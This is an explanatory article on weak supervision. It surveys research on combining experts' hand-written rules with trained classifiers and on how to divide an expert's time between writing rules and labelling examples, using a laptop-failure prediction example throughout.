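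*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to combine expert rules with a trained model without retraining it. In one example, a lender approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree. When the lender lowers the age limit to 26, a model trained on decisions made under the old policy may still reject a 28-year-old.

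Under a hard constraint, the new rule's answer replaces the model's, and the lender approves the application. Under a soft constraint, the system changes the applicant's age to 31, just past the old limit, and runs the model again. If the model now approves, age was the obstacle and the new policy has removed it. If the model still rejects the application, perhaps because of unpaid debts, the rejection stands. The soft constraint corrects the outdated age limit and keeps the rest of what the model learned.

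Daly and colleagues tested the soft and hard constraints on four standard datasets with a simulated expert, whose rules came from a program with access to all the data. The soft constraint was usually better when the model had enough training data. The hard constraint did better on noughts and crosses, where exact rules determine the winner. It also did better when the model was trained on only 2 per cent of the data, because the soft constraint runs the model again on a changed input, which doesn't help much when the model is so poor. A real expert's rules would contain more errors, and the hard constraint would pass all of them on.

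Whether a fallible rule should override a model depends on how often the rule is right when the two disagree. The rule's overall precision can be misleading. Suppose a rule covers 100 computers and is right about 90 of them. The base model gives the same answer for 85, and all 85 answers are correct. On the other 15, the rule is right five times and the model ten times. The model alone gets 95 right, so letting a rule with 90 per cent precision override it would add five errors. The engineer's disk rule has a lower precision of 75 per cent, but it disagreed with the base model on all four computers it covered and was right about three of them. Overriding the model was worthwhile in that case if a false alarm is about as bad as a missed failure.

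*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) combines averaging and overriding. Its rules are sentences such as "if food is described as bomb, then food is good", and it isn't always obvious whether the condition holds. A trained component called a gate estimates the probability that it does, and that probability becomes the weight of the rule's answer in the final score. If the gate estimates a 90 per cent chance that a rule for "trouble" applies to a case with a base score of 0.30, the final score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.93. If the estimate is 2 per cent, the final score is 0.31, so a rule that is unlikely to apply barely affects the result.

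The researchers tested this on restaurant reviews that gave different opinions of the food and the service, using rules that let one of the two decide the label. The model's prediction matched the applicable rule 80 per cent of the time, up from 54 per cent without the rules. Where the rule didn't apply, over 99 per cent of predictions stayed the same. For a rule like the engineer's, whose condition is either true or false, the gate would always be 0 or 1 and the method would become an ordinary override.

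*RCProb* (2026) describes two common ways to resolve a conflict between overriding rules. In a decision list, the system checks the rules in order and uses the first that matches. In the other method, it adds up the probabilities from all the matching rules and rescales them. If one rule gives a laptop a 75 per cent chance of trouble and another gives it 20 per cent, a decision list returns the figure from whichever rule comes first, while the second method returns 47.5 per cent. Both methods use a default rule for cases that no other rule matches, and the base model can serve as that default.

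When a missed problem is much worse than a false alarm, the system can have several sources judge every case and always use the most cautious verdict. Handschuh and colleagues call this pattern "Fail-Safe Union". The sources may include language models and rules. A missing verdict also counts as a reason for caution, so a dangerous case can't get through because a program crashed. But the pattern works only if every source is supposed to answer every time. The engineer's rule is designed to abstain on half the computers, and treating those abstentions as warnings would send all eight computers for inspection.

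A team that can retrain the model can instead build the rules into it. *Co-creating a globally interpretable model with human input* (Nair, 2023) describes a program that searches for a short set of rules that fits the data, with a penalty for each expert rule it leaves out. If the penalty is 5 per cent of the dataset's size and there are 400 cases, the program drops an expert rule only when doing so prevents more than about 20 errors. The team can also make a rule compulsory if it must hold. In a test on noughts and crosses with 5 per cent of the data, the program's median accuracy was 59 per cent without expert rules, but it produced a perfect model when Nair supplied all eight winning lines as rules.

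## Using expert rules to label data and train a new model

Expert rules can also be used only to create training data. A team applies the rules to a large set of unlabelled cases, trains a new model on the resulting labels, and then uses that model without the rules. Researchers call this weak supervision.

The new model can learn things that the rules don't contain. If computers that match the disk rule also tend to start up slowly, the model may learn that a slow start-up is a warning sign, even in a computer with 11 per cent of its disk free. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example from a project to find sentences in which a chemical causes a disease. One sentence described myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, "presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". None of the project's 33 rules gave it a label, but a neural network trained on the rules' labels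 classified it correctly.

The rules can even use information that won't be available when the new model is in use. An engineer could write a rule about repair notes, which exist only for past failures, and the new model could learn to predict the same failures from daily readings.

### From rules to a trained model

The procedure has four steps.

1. Run every rule on every unlabelled case and record its answer, or that it abstained.
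2. Estimate how reliable each rule is.
3. Where rules conflict, combine their answers into one weak label, preferably a probability.
4. Train the new model on the weak labels together with any true labels.

A majority vote is the simplest way to settle a conflict, and it skips the second step. Suppose three rules are right 90, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. For one laptop, the first returns "trouble" and the other two return "healthy", so the majority answer is "healthy".

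To account for the rules' reliability, we assume that they make errors independently and that half of all laptops have trouble. The chance of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108 if this laptop is going to have trouble and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 if it is going to stay healthy. The probability of trouble is therefore 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.042) = 0.72, even though two of the three rules predict that the laptop will stay healthy. If only one laptop in ten had trouble, the same answers would give a probability of about 0.22.

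The new model then learns by minimising a loss with two parts:

total loss = loss on true labels + λ × loss on weak labels

The first part is the same cross-entropy loss that Nikitin and Kaski use, averaged over the labelled cases. For a weakly labelled case, let q be the weak label's probability of trouble and p the model's. The loss on that case is

−q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and the second part averages this over all such cases. With q at 0.72, the loss is 0.62 if the model predicts 0.60, and it reaches its minimum of 0.59 when the model also predicts 0.72. The model thus learns to be as unsure as the evidence. If the team rounded the weak label up to a definite "trouble", training would push the model towards certainty.

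The balancing weight, λ, sets how much the weak labels count. At 0 the rules have no effect on training, and at a very high value the true labels have almost none. The effect of a given λ depends on whether the formula uses averages or totals. Suppose there are 40 true labels and 4,000 weak ones. With averages, as in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, setting λ to 1 makes each true label count 100 times as much as a weak one. With totals, the same setting makes every label count equally, so the weak labels together far outweigh the true ones. A team can choose λ by testing several values on labelled cases kept out of training.

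### Estimating reliability without labels

A team that has labelled cases can measure the accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 by counting how often each rule is right. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) describes a search system built this way, which needed hundreds to thousands of labelled examples, or a few hours of work by an annotation team.

The team can also estimate the rules' accuracy without any labels, from how often the rules agree. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to rules written by users. Suppose that three rules each cover every case, that they err independently, and that each is as accurate on healthy laptops as on failing ones. If their accuracies are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the first and second will agree on 66 per cent of laptops, the first and third on 58 per cent, and the second and third on 54 per cent. The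 team can observe these three figures without knowing what happened to any laptop.

To work backwards, we define a rule's edge as twice its accuracy minus 1, so a coin toss has an edge of 0 and a perfect rule has an edge of 1. For two independent rules, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of their edges. The three products here are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of the first rule's edge. Its edge is therefore 0.8, and its accuracy is 0.9. The same method gives the other two accuracies.

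Three rules with accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 would agree exactly as often as rules with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, so the team also has to assume that its rules are generally better than chance. This assumption is usually safe with an expert's rules.

Data programming uses a more general method, maximum likelihood, which estimates each rule's accuracy and coverage by choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. The method allows rules to abstain. Ratner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, adding unlabelled data reduces the new model's error at the same rate as adding labelled data would.

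One of those conditions is hard to accept. It requires that a case's other features give no further information about its label once the rules' answers are known. If that were strictly true, a model could learn nothing about cases on which every rule abstains, so the proof can't explain Snorkel's success with the magnesium sentence.

The benefit of estimating reliability varies. In three text-analysis projects, the developers had first run their rules in order and used the first answer. Switching to data programming raised F1 by an average of 2.34 points. In five later applications of Snorkel, which automates the procedure, estimated weights made the labels between 0.1 and 7.0 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. Ratner and colleagues expect the largest gains when each case has a moderate number of answers, because very few answers seldom conflict and the majority is usually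 right when there are very many.

However, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) later found in *Stronger Than You Think* that a majority vote did at least as well as Snorkel's weights in most of their tests. In *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025), a majority vote was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 54 to 62 per cent for three methods that estimate reliability. It makes sense to try the majority vote first and use the weights only if they do better on some labelled cases.

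### When two rules are really one

A duplicated rule is counted twice, just as the model's own estimate is when an engineer repeats it. If trouble and health are equally likely beforehand, a "trouble" result from a rule with an accuracy of 0.8 raises the probability of trouble to 0.80. Treating two copies of that rule as independent raises it to 0.94.

Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies are common. One engineer might write "less than 10 per cent of disk free" and another "less than 25 gigabytes free", which are almost the same on a 256-gigabyte disk.

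Near-copies do even more damage when reliability is estimated from agreement, because they agree with each other whether or not they are right. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme example with ten rules. Five always give the same answer as each other and are right half the time. The other five are independent and right 99 per cent of the time. A method that assumes all ten are independent rates the first five as 100 per cent accurate and the other five as 50 per cent accurate.

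One remedy is for rule writers to state how their rules are related. In data programming, they can mark two rules as similar, or mark one as correcting another's mistakes, as an exception does in ripple-down rules. This raised F1 by 2.3 points on a task that involved finding disease names. Snorkel can also search for related rules automatically, which took 15 seconds for 100 rules and 10,000 cases. When the researchers pooled 125 rules that different people had written for one task, the version that allowed for related rules reached an F1 of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best individual's rules.

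The same problem arises when several language models judge each case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth can be estimated as

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For two copies of one rule, φ is 1 and the result is one vote. For the nine models φ was 0.391, so they were worth only 2.18 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

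Kohli found that the established weighting methods recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost through shared errors, even with access to the right answers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes modelling the links between judges directly, so that their agreement counts for less. This can correct overconfidence but can't supply evidence that none of the judges has. An expert's rule may therefore be more valuable than a tenth language model, if the expert's errors differ from the models'.

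### Learning where a rule stops applying

Experts tend to state rules too broadly. An expert who reads "I highly recommend this phone" may write a rule that "highly recommend" means a positive review, but that rule mislabels "I would highly recommend this phone if it weren't for their poor service". Giving the rule a lower weight everywhere would also weaken it on the reviews it labels correctly.

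In *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars*, Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) instead try to learn where each rule fails. They store every rule with the labelled example that prompted it, called an exemplar, and train two networks together. One predicts the label, and the other predicts whether a rule should apply to a case that meets its condition.

The second network starts with some known answers. A rule applies to its own exemplar, so the disk rule applies to laptop A. It doesn't apply to a labelled case that it gets wrong, such as laptop E. For unlabelled cases, training uses the principle that if a rule applies, its answer must be right. Let r be the estimated probability that the rule applies and p the probability that the first network gives to the rule's answer. The penalty is

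−ln(1 − r(1 − p))

Suppose a server with a very large disk meets the condition of the disk rule. The second network gives a 90 per cent probability that the rule applies, but the first gives only a 20 per cent probability of trouble. The penalty is then −ln(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 1.27. Training can reduce it to 0.09 by raising the first network's probability to 90 per cent, or to 0.08 by lowering the second network's probability to 10 per cent. True labels on similar machines and other rules that cover the server influence which of these happens.

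This does a similar job to the similarity term in Nikitin and Kaski's formula, except that nobody has to decide in advance what makes two machines similar.

The researchers compared several methods with a model trained only on the true labels. One dataset consisted of questions to be sorted by the type of answer they require. The researchers labelled 68 of these questions and turned each into a rule. Writing the rules took 90 minutes. The rules covered 4,637 unlabelled questions but were right only 64 per cent of the time. The table shows how much each method changed the score, in percentage points of accuracy or F1.

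| Use of the rules | Questions | Restaurant searches | YouTube spam | Text-message spam | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | −1.4 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +3.5 | +0.9 |
| Snorkel's weights | −0.7 | 0.0 | +2.7 | +3.5 | +1.0 |
| Learning where rules apply | +11.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 | +4.2 | +1.7 |

The large gain on questions came where the rules were poor and left more to correct. The precision of the poor rules rose from 64 to 98 per cent once the second network had excluded the cases where it predicted that a rule didn't apply.

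The exemplars seem to have contributed little. When Awasthi and colleagues trained the second network without the information that each rule applied to its exemplar, accuracy on questions fell only from 84.5 to 83.8 per cent, and the score on text messages rose slightly. But the exemplars remained in the training data as ordinary labelled cases, so the network could still learn from them. A team that no longer knows which case prompted which rule can probably still use the method.

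### ASTRA and weights for each case

Rules also leave many cases uncovered, a weakness that *Self-Training with Weak Supervision* (Karamanolakis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) addresses. Across the paper's six datasets, an average of 40 per cent of cases matched no rule, and 66 per cent matched fewer than two. Agreement between rules gives little information when they seldom overlap.

Their system, ASTRA, uses the new model's own predictions as another source of weak labels. It first trains the model, called the student, on the few true labels. The student then makes a prediction for every unlabelled case. A second network, the teacher, combines that prediction with the labels from any rules that apply, and the student trains on the result. The two repeat this until the predictions settle.

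The teacher gives each source a weight between 0 and 1 that can differ from case to case. Any unused weight goes to an even split between the possible answers. Suppose that for one laptop a rule for "trouble" gets a weight of 0.9, a rule for "healthy" gets 0.1, and the student, which puts the chance of trouble at 0.30, gets 0.5. The three weights add up to 1.5 out of a possible 3, so the remaining 1.5 goes to the even split. The combined probability of trouble is

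(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.5) / 3 = 0.60

A question about the name of President Lyndon Johnson's reform programme shows why this can help. Two rules labelled it as a question about a person, one because of the word "president" and the other because of "called". A third rule labelled it as asking for a thing, and a fourth as asking for a description. A majority vote would have picked "person". The teacher gave no weight to the "called" rule or the description rule, gave full weight to the other two rules and to the student, and correctly labelled the question "thing".

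The teacher learns its weights partly from true labels. On unlabelled cases, it is also rewarded for confident answers, which leads it to give more weight to sources that agree. If two rules agree and a third does not, the reward is highest when the third gets no weight. Rules that are near-copies of each other could therefore still outvote a better rule, unless the true labels or the student's predictions lower their weights.

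Across the six datasets, ASTRA averaged about 82 and Snorkel about 76. A student that trained repeatedly on its own predictions, without any rules, averaged about 77. So on these tasks, the unlabelled data alone helped slightly more than Snorkel's use of the rules. ASTRA's advantage over the student without rules came mostly from two datasets, questions and married couples. On text-message spam, the advantage was only 0.2 points.

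It isn't clear whether ASTRA is better than the method of Awasthi and colleagues, which learns where rules apply. Karamanolakis and colleagues report 80.3 per cent for ASTRA on the questions and 75.5 per cent for the other method, but Awasthi and colleagues had reported more than 84 per cent for it. The two teams also got different results from training on true labels alone, so their setups evidently differed.

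### Rules as constraints on average predictions

When a rule is right 75 per cent of the time, the engineer can specify that about three-quarters of the computers that meet her condition will have trouble, and let the model predict which ones. She doesn't have to use the rule to label each computer.

The generalized expectation method adds a penalty to the training loss for any gap between the model's average prediction and the expert's figure. The disk rule covers computers A, B, E and G. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.97, the average matches the expert's figure of 0.75, so the model can predict that E is healthy without a penalty. If each of the four had a weak label of 0.75 instead, training would push the prediction for E up towards 0.75.

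Posterior regularization uses such constraints differently, by alternating between two steps. It adjusts the model's current predictions as little as possible to satisfy the constraint, then trains the model towards the adjusted predictions. Suppose the model gives the four computers 0.60, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, which average 0.40. The closest predictions that average 0.75 are about 0.91, 0.87, 0.42 and 0.81. The order stays the same, with E still the least suspicious.

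However, an average doesn't identify the exceptions. A model could satisfy the constraint by predicting trouble for E and health for A, so it needs true labels or other informative data to get the individual cases right. The expert also has to know the proportion, which may change when the company buys different machines.

Awasthi and colleagues tested a form of posterior regularization on their five datasets. It did better than training on true labels alone only on text-message spam, by 1.8 points, and did 2.9 points worse on YouTube spam. When Karamanolakis and colleagues repeated the comparison on six datasets, it did slightly or moderately better on four. Both teams were also comparing it with a method of their own. Awasthi and colleagues used the if-then principle for individual cases as their constraint, rather than an expert's estimate of a proportion, so their result is weak evidence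 about the kind of constraint described here.

### Whether rules still help when language models can label

These methods date from when the main alternative was paying people for labels. Even then, their benefit was disputed. On many standard benchmarks, a model trained on about 50 true labels did as well as one trained with rules.

Zhang and colleagues argue that those benchmarks were too easy. They measured how many true labels a model needs to match one trained on the same labels plus the rules. It needed fewer than 200 on four of six older benchmarks, but more than 1,000 on two harder tasks. One of the harder tasks was sorting customers' messages to a bank into 77 types, using 209 keyword rules. With about 60 true labels, the rules raised accuracy from 24 to 57 per cent, but with 1,000 labels they raised it only from 85 to 87 per cent. The label count for this task leaves out the roughly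 250 labelled examples that the rule writers consulted and the time they spent writing the rules.

The quality of the rules also mattered. For a task about how chemicals affect proteins, the researchers revised an existing set of rules with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience. Precision rose from 55 to 63 per cent, and the number of true labels needed to match the rules' F1 score doubled from about 800 to 1,600.

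Labelling with a language model is a stronger alternative. In *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, GPT-4o labelled cases more accurately than repaired rules did on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, a chemistry task, it scored 27.4 per cent and the rules scored 37.9 per cent. Its labels cost $254 in total. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so they may now do at least as well as the rules on chemistry. GPT-4o also labelled the cases without seeing the rules. Including an expert's rules in its instructions might have improved its labels, but the experiment didn't test that.

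GPT-4o was less good at writing rules. For the bank's messages, its rules covered 98 per cent of cases with 62 per cent precision, while the human-written rules covered 58 per cent with 81 per cent precision. For unfair clauses in terms of service, its rules had 15 per cent precision, while a law student's had 91 per cent. One of its rules for text messages treated words such as "call" and "message" as signs of a genuine message, although both are common in spam. *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* found that precision mattered more than coverage for training the new model, so broad, imprecise rules are a poor choice.

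In more recent work, language models often replace the rules, while the rest of the procedure stays the same. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes classifiers trained only on a language model's labels. They performed nearly as well as, or better than, classifiers trained on experts' labels, and better than the language models that supplied the labels. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) uses a language model to judge each candidate label in context instead of combining the outputs of many rules. Its final evaluation still relies on cases that people labelled.

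Other researchers apply the same statistics to different kinds of rules. *CARE* (2026) treats each language model or prompt as a fallible rule, and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) does the same with programs that check a language model's answers. Researchers also still use hand-designed checks where nobody has reliable labels. *SALUS* (2026) looks for mistakes in the answer keys of benchmarks that ask a model to turn questions into database queries. It combines several imperfect checks, such as whether a query's results are consistent and whether its structure fits the question, and estimates how reliable each check is from how much they agree.

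An expert's rules are most likely to help when they contain knowledge that a language model couldn't have read, such as how one company's new laptops behave when their small disks fill up. The benchmarks in these studies are mostly public text, where a language model has the greatest advantage, so they don't measure how much such private knowledge helps.

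## Dividing an expert's time between rules and labels

If the engineer can spare an hour this week to improve the prediction system, she could label computers, state rules or do some of both. The best split depends on how much a minute of each improves the model.

### Pricing a rule in labels

Suppose a label takes an expert half a minute and a rule takes her five minutes, including the time to check its translation into code. A rule then takes as long as ten labels, so in an hour she can provide either 120 labels or 12 rules.

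The team can estimate the value of a label from past training. If the last 100 labels raised the model's accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent, each added about 0.04 percentage points, and the next ten should add roughly 0.4. For a rule that overrides the model, the gain is

gain = coverage × (precision − model's accuracy on the covered cases)

The figures below are invented. The disk rule is the engineer's usual one, applied to the whole company. The driver rule flags computers with a particular graphics driver.

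| | Disk rule | Driver rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10% | 2% |
| Precision | 75% | 85% |
| Model's accuracy on covered cases | 40% | 75% |
| Gain from the rule | 3.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Gain from ten labels | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |

The disk rule is a better use of five minutes than ten labels. It is worth about 87 labels, so the engineer could spend almost 44 minutes on it before labelling became the better choice. The driver rule is worth only five labels, or two and a half minutes of labelling. It is more precise than the disk rule, but it covers few computers, and the model is already right about most of them.

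The number of weak labels doesn't show this difference. On 5,000 unlabelled computers, five minutes spent on the driver rule produces 100 weak labels, about 85 of them right, while five minutes of labelling produces ten true labels. But most of the 85 match what the model already predicts. If the team uses the rules to train a new model, the gain may be larger than the formula suggests, and measuring it requires retraining.

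Checking a rule can also require labels. If the company has no record of which computers failed, checking the disk rule on ten of the computers it covers takes ten more labels, which doubles the expert time spent on the rule.

As the hour goes on, the model learns less from each further label, and the expert eventually runs out of good rules. Settles (2011), in *Closing the Loop*, simulated an expert who could label whole documents or single words, for example by marking "inning" as a sign of baseball. On three of four collections of text, 90 extra word labels improved accuracy much more than 100 document labels did. On the fourth, a set of Reuters news stories, the extra word labels did harm. The simulated expert had to keep labelling words after the useful ones were gone, and it marked "south" as a sign of a story about company acquisitions. Settles suggests that a person would stop at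 that point and go back to labelling documents.

It therefore makes sense to switch between rules and labels, depending on which currently adds more per minute. The split can also vary from case to case. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) studies a similar choice between asking people to label an item and asking them to state a preference. Its method sets the probability of requesting each kind of judgement for each item and keeps the expected total cost within the budget.

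### INTERVAL: one label, then one rule

In *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano tested a mixture of rules and labels on six text datasets. The tasks were to find spam in YouTube comments and text messages, tell positive from negative reviews on two websites, and sort questions and news stories by type.

Their system, INTERVAL, starts with 20 labelled texts per category and no rules. It picks a text from a group of similar ones that the model is unsure about, and the expert labels it. A program then searches for rules that would give that text the same label. A candidate rule must cover at least 100 unlabelled texts and be right on at least 75 per cent of the labelled texts it covers. The expert accepts or rejects the most precise candidate, and the model trains on all the labels and accepted rules.

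A rule's condition can be a keyword in the text or a word that a language model uses to complete a sentence about the text. For a restaurant review, the program asks the model to complete the sentence "Overall, the experience is ...", and a candidate rule might be that "terrible" means a negative review. This rule could apply to a review that says only that the customer has been three times and won't go back. For a news story about India's prime minister, the program proposed both "prime minister" and "international" as signs of world news. The expert accepted "prime minister" but rejected "international", which also appears in business stories.

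The table compares INTERVAL with the best label-only method by average F1 across the six datasets. Each label or rule counts as one query.

| Queries | Labels only | Labels and rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.4 | 76.2 |
| 50 | 73.9 | 81.1 |
| 100 | 76.1 | 82.8 |
| 250 | 79.9 | 86.2 |

The model scored 68.0 before any queries, and a model trained on every true label scored 88.0. Ten queries that mixed texts and rules worked as well as 100 labels. After 100 mixed queries, the expert had judged 50 texts and 50 rules.

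Labels and rules worked better together than either did alone. With 100 queries, rules alone scored 78.2 and labels alone 76.1. Combining them, with one candidate rule per label, scored 82.8. Allowing two candidate rules per label raised the score only to 83.0, and allowing five lowered it to 82.1, because the extra candidates were less accurate or repeated others, and they used up queries that could have gone to new texts. The variety of conditions also helped, since the score fell to 79.7 without the language model's completions and to 80.2 without words and phrases from the text.

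These comparisons assume that a rule takes as long as a label. To find the break-even point, the researchers fixed the budget at the time needed for 100 labels and raised the assumed time per rule until the mixture lost its advantage. On average, a rule could take 5.2 times as long as a label. The figure was 2 for questions, 4 for news and both kinds of spam, 8 for film reviews and 9 for Yelp reviews. For Yelp, this means that ten labels and ten rules did at least as well as 100 labels. If a rule takes 77 seconds, as in the pathology logs, the average figure implies that rules are worthwhile when a label takes about 15 seconds or more.

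However, much of INTERVAL's advantage came from the program that found the rules. When the researchers used its candidate rules without anyone checking them, the average score was 77.5, already higher than 100 labels achieved. The expert's 100 answers added only about five points to that. A fairer test of the expert's time would have given the label-only method the unchecked rules too.

The expert was also simulated. It used the true labels of the whole dataset to calculate how often a candidate rule was right on the texts it covered, and accepted the rule if that share was above a set threshold. A real expert would have to guess the share. Because the simulated expert never wrote a rule, the break-even time applies to judging a proposed rule, not to writing one.

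Proposing rules is now very cheap. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) reports a cost of 0.5 to 13 cents per 1,000 examples for a system that generates its own rules with GPT-4.1 and other tools. So the main expense is the expert's time spent judging the rules.

Some evidence from real people suggests that this can be quick. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) found that people took a fifth as long to judge whether a word was relevant to a topic as to label a document. People identified over half of the most useful words, but they could miss ones they didn't understand. In financial news, for example, "ct" is a strong sign of a story about earnings, but people need to know that it stands for "cents" to recognise this. A rule with three conditions would take longer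 to judge than a single word, but it could take many times longer and still stay below INTERVAL's break-even figure.

### Precision usually matters more than coverage

An expert with ten minutes left could make an existing rule more precise or write a broader one. To find out which helps more, Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano took the rules that experts had already written for the six datasets. They drew random subsets of these rules, combined them in several ways and trained different models on the resulting labels, with over 1,000 combinations per dataset. They then looked for the weight w at which

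precision^w × coverage^(1 − w)

best predicted the trained model's F1. Here, precision and coverage describe the combined labels from a whole set of rules. A weight above 0.5 means that precision matters more.

The weight on precision was above 0.5 on every dataset. It was 1.00 for text-message spam, between 0.70 and 0.80 for four of the others, and only 0.54 for news. These differences can change which set of rules is better. Suppose one set covers 40 per cent of cases with 90 per cent precision, and another covers 80 per cent with 70 per cent precision. The precise set scores higher at the weight for YouTube spam, 0.80 (0.77 against 0.72), but the broad set scores higher at the weight for news (0.74 against 0.62).

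The formula for an overriding rule suggests one reason precision matters so much. If the model is right on 60 per cent of the covered cases, raising a rule's precision from 70 to 80 per cent doubles its gain. If precision stayed at 70 per cent, the engineer would have to double the rule's coverage to get the same improvement. The researchers suggest concentrating on precision once the rules cover more than half the cases.

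They also found that rules can be useful even when their own labels score badly. On YouTube spam, some sets of rules had an F1 of 0.2 or less, yet models trained on them scored 0.8 or more. A team that discarded rules for a low F1 could therefore lose good ones, so it is safer to judge rules by the models trained on them.

### People writing rules against people labelling

*Rule Writing or Annotation* (Ngai and Yarowsky, 2000), an older study with real people, found that labels worked better than rules for the task of marking simple noun phrases in newspaper sentences, such as "the man" in "the man ran".

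Seven computer science students marked ten batches of 50 sentences, averaging 17 minutes per batch. The sentences were selected by how much three models, trained on different parts of the data, disagreed on them. Another 17 students each spent between an hour and a half and nine hours writing search patterns to find the phrases. Both groups started with the same 100 correctly marked sentences.

The researchers gave the rule writers an advantage by comparing only the best six of the 17 with all seven annotators. Even so, the systems trained on labels did significantly better from 100 minutes of work up to at least two and a half hours. After that, the rule writers' results varied too much for a firm conclusion, but the average for labels was still higher.

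Ngai and Yarowsky give several advantages of labeling over writing rules. Someone labeling a sentence can ignore earlier sentences, but someone adding a rule to an ordered list has to remember how it interacts with the others. Two people's labels can go into one file, whereas merging two lists of rules is very difficult. A better learning algorithm can later use old labels, but an old list of rules improves only if someone revises it.

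These problems are less serious when rules only supplement a trained model, but the students' rules were used alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence against replacing labels with rules, but it doesn't show whether an annotator should have stopped labeling after 80 minutes and spent the last 20 on rules.

The study also shows a weakness of simulations like INTERVAL's, in which the expert always gives the true label. When the annotators marked another 100 sentences, their F1 against the official answers ranged from 84 to 93, and each annotator's errors limited the system trained on their labels. Faster annotators tended to produce worse systems from the same 500 sentences, but the gap was much smaller per minute of work.

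A more recent comparison found a smaller difference between rules and labels. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Each person spent 15 minutes labelling examples, 15 minutes writing keyword rules and 15 minutes writing instructions for a language model. Precision was about 10 percentage points higher with rules than with labels, but the difference in F1 was under 4 points and not statistically significant. People found labelling less frustrating and less mentally demanding.

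Instructions for the language model gave an F1 about 11 points higher than rules and 14 points higher than labels. The instructions reached 95 per cent of their best F1 within five minutes on average, and then people struggled to improve them. The filters built from rules and labels were still improving at the end. The language model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current one would probably do better. For text that a language model understands well, an expert may do best to spend a few minutes on instructions before choosing between rules and labels.

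### Rankings and selections

Counting queries instead of minutes can be misleading, as rankings show. *Beyond Labels* compares three ways to teach a model which words are positive and which are negative. A person can label one word, pick the most positive or most negative of four words and label it, or rank all four and mark where the positive words end.

Richer answers contain more information. A label has two possible values, so it contains at most one bit. An expert who selects one of four words and labels it can give eight possible answers, or up to three bits. An expert who ranks four words and places a dividing line can choose from 24 rankings and five positions for the line, which makes 120 possible answers, or up to about 6.9 bits. But richer answers take longer, as the table shows. The last column gives the total time, which is the number of queries multiplied by the time for each.

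| Query | Queries to reach 75% accuracy | Seconds per query | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
| Select from four and label | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and divide | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking reduces the number of queries by 85 per cent but the time by only about 42 per cent. Selection needs more than twice as many queries as ranking, yet it takes slightly less time.

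The response times come from real people, 83 for selection and 63 for ranking after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. The learning was simulated, using answers generated from existing ratings of the words. The study didn't time plain labels, so the real saving could be larger or smaller. The 4.4 seconds matches the average of what the selection and ranking formulas predict for a list of one word.

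The researchers estimate that ranking ten words at a time would be best. In their simulation, this took over 57 per cent less total time than using labels. But they timed only lists of two to eight words, and people may slow down more than expected on a longer list.

INTERVAL's results need the same conversion from queries to minutes. If judging a rule takes three times as long as giving a label, 50 labels and 50 rules take as long as 200 labels. The mixture would still do better on the six datasets, where it scored 82.8 and 200 labels scored 79.3.

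### A pilot with one's own experts

None of these studies measured how long an engineer takes to state a rule about laptops, so a company has to measure that itself, in a pilot that could take one afternoon per expert. According to *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022), actual working time is probably the best measure of cost, especially for comparing rules with labels.

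1. Set aside test cases with known outcomes, similar to those the system will meet in use.
2. Let the expert practise both tasks, then have her work in four blocks of 20 minutes: labels, rules, rules, labels. Start half of the experts with rules instead.
3. Record all the time that people spend on each task, including failed attempts, but leave out time spent waiting for the computer.
4. Starting from the same base model each time, train one version on the labels, one on the rules and one on both. Repeat this with the feedback collected after every five minutes of work.
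5. Score every version on the test cases, and calculate how much accuracy each task added per minute in its last block.
6. Spend the next few hours mainly on the task that added more, then measure again.

The labelling blocks should use the cases that the system would choose. Active learning tends to pick difficult, ambiguous cases, according to the survey, so timing random cases would underestimate how long labels take. The time per usable rule should include the time spent on rules that failed. If the engineer spends 25 minutes on five rules and two of them fail the checks, each usable rule took more than eight minutes. If a programmer also has to translate the rules, the company should compare costs instead of time, because the two people may earn different wages.

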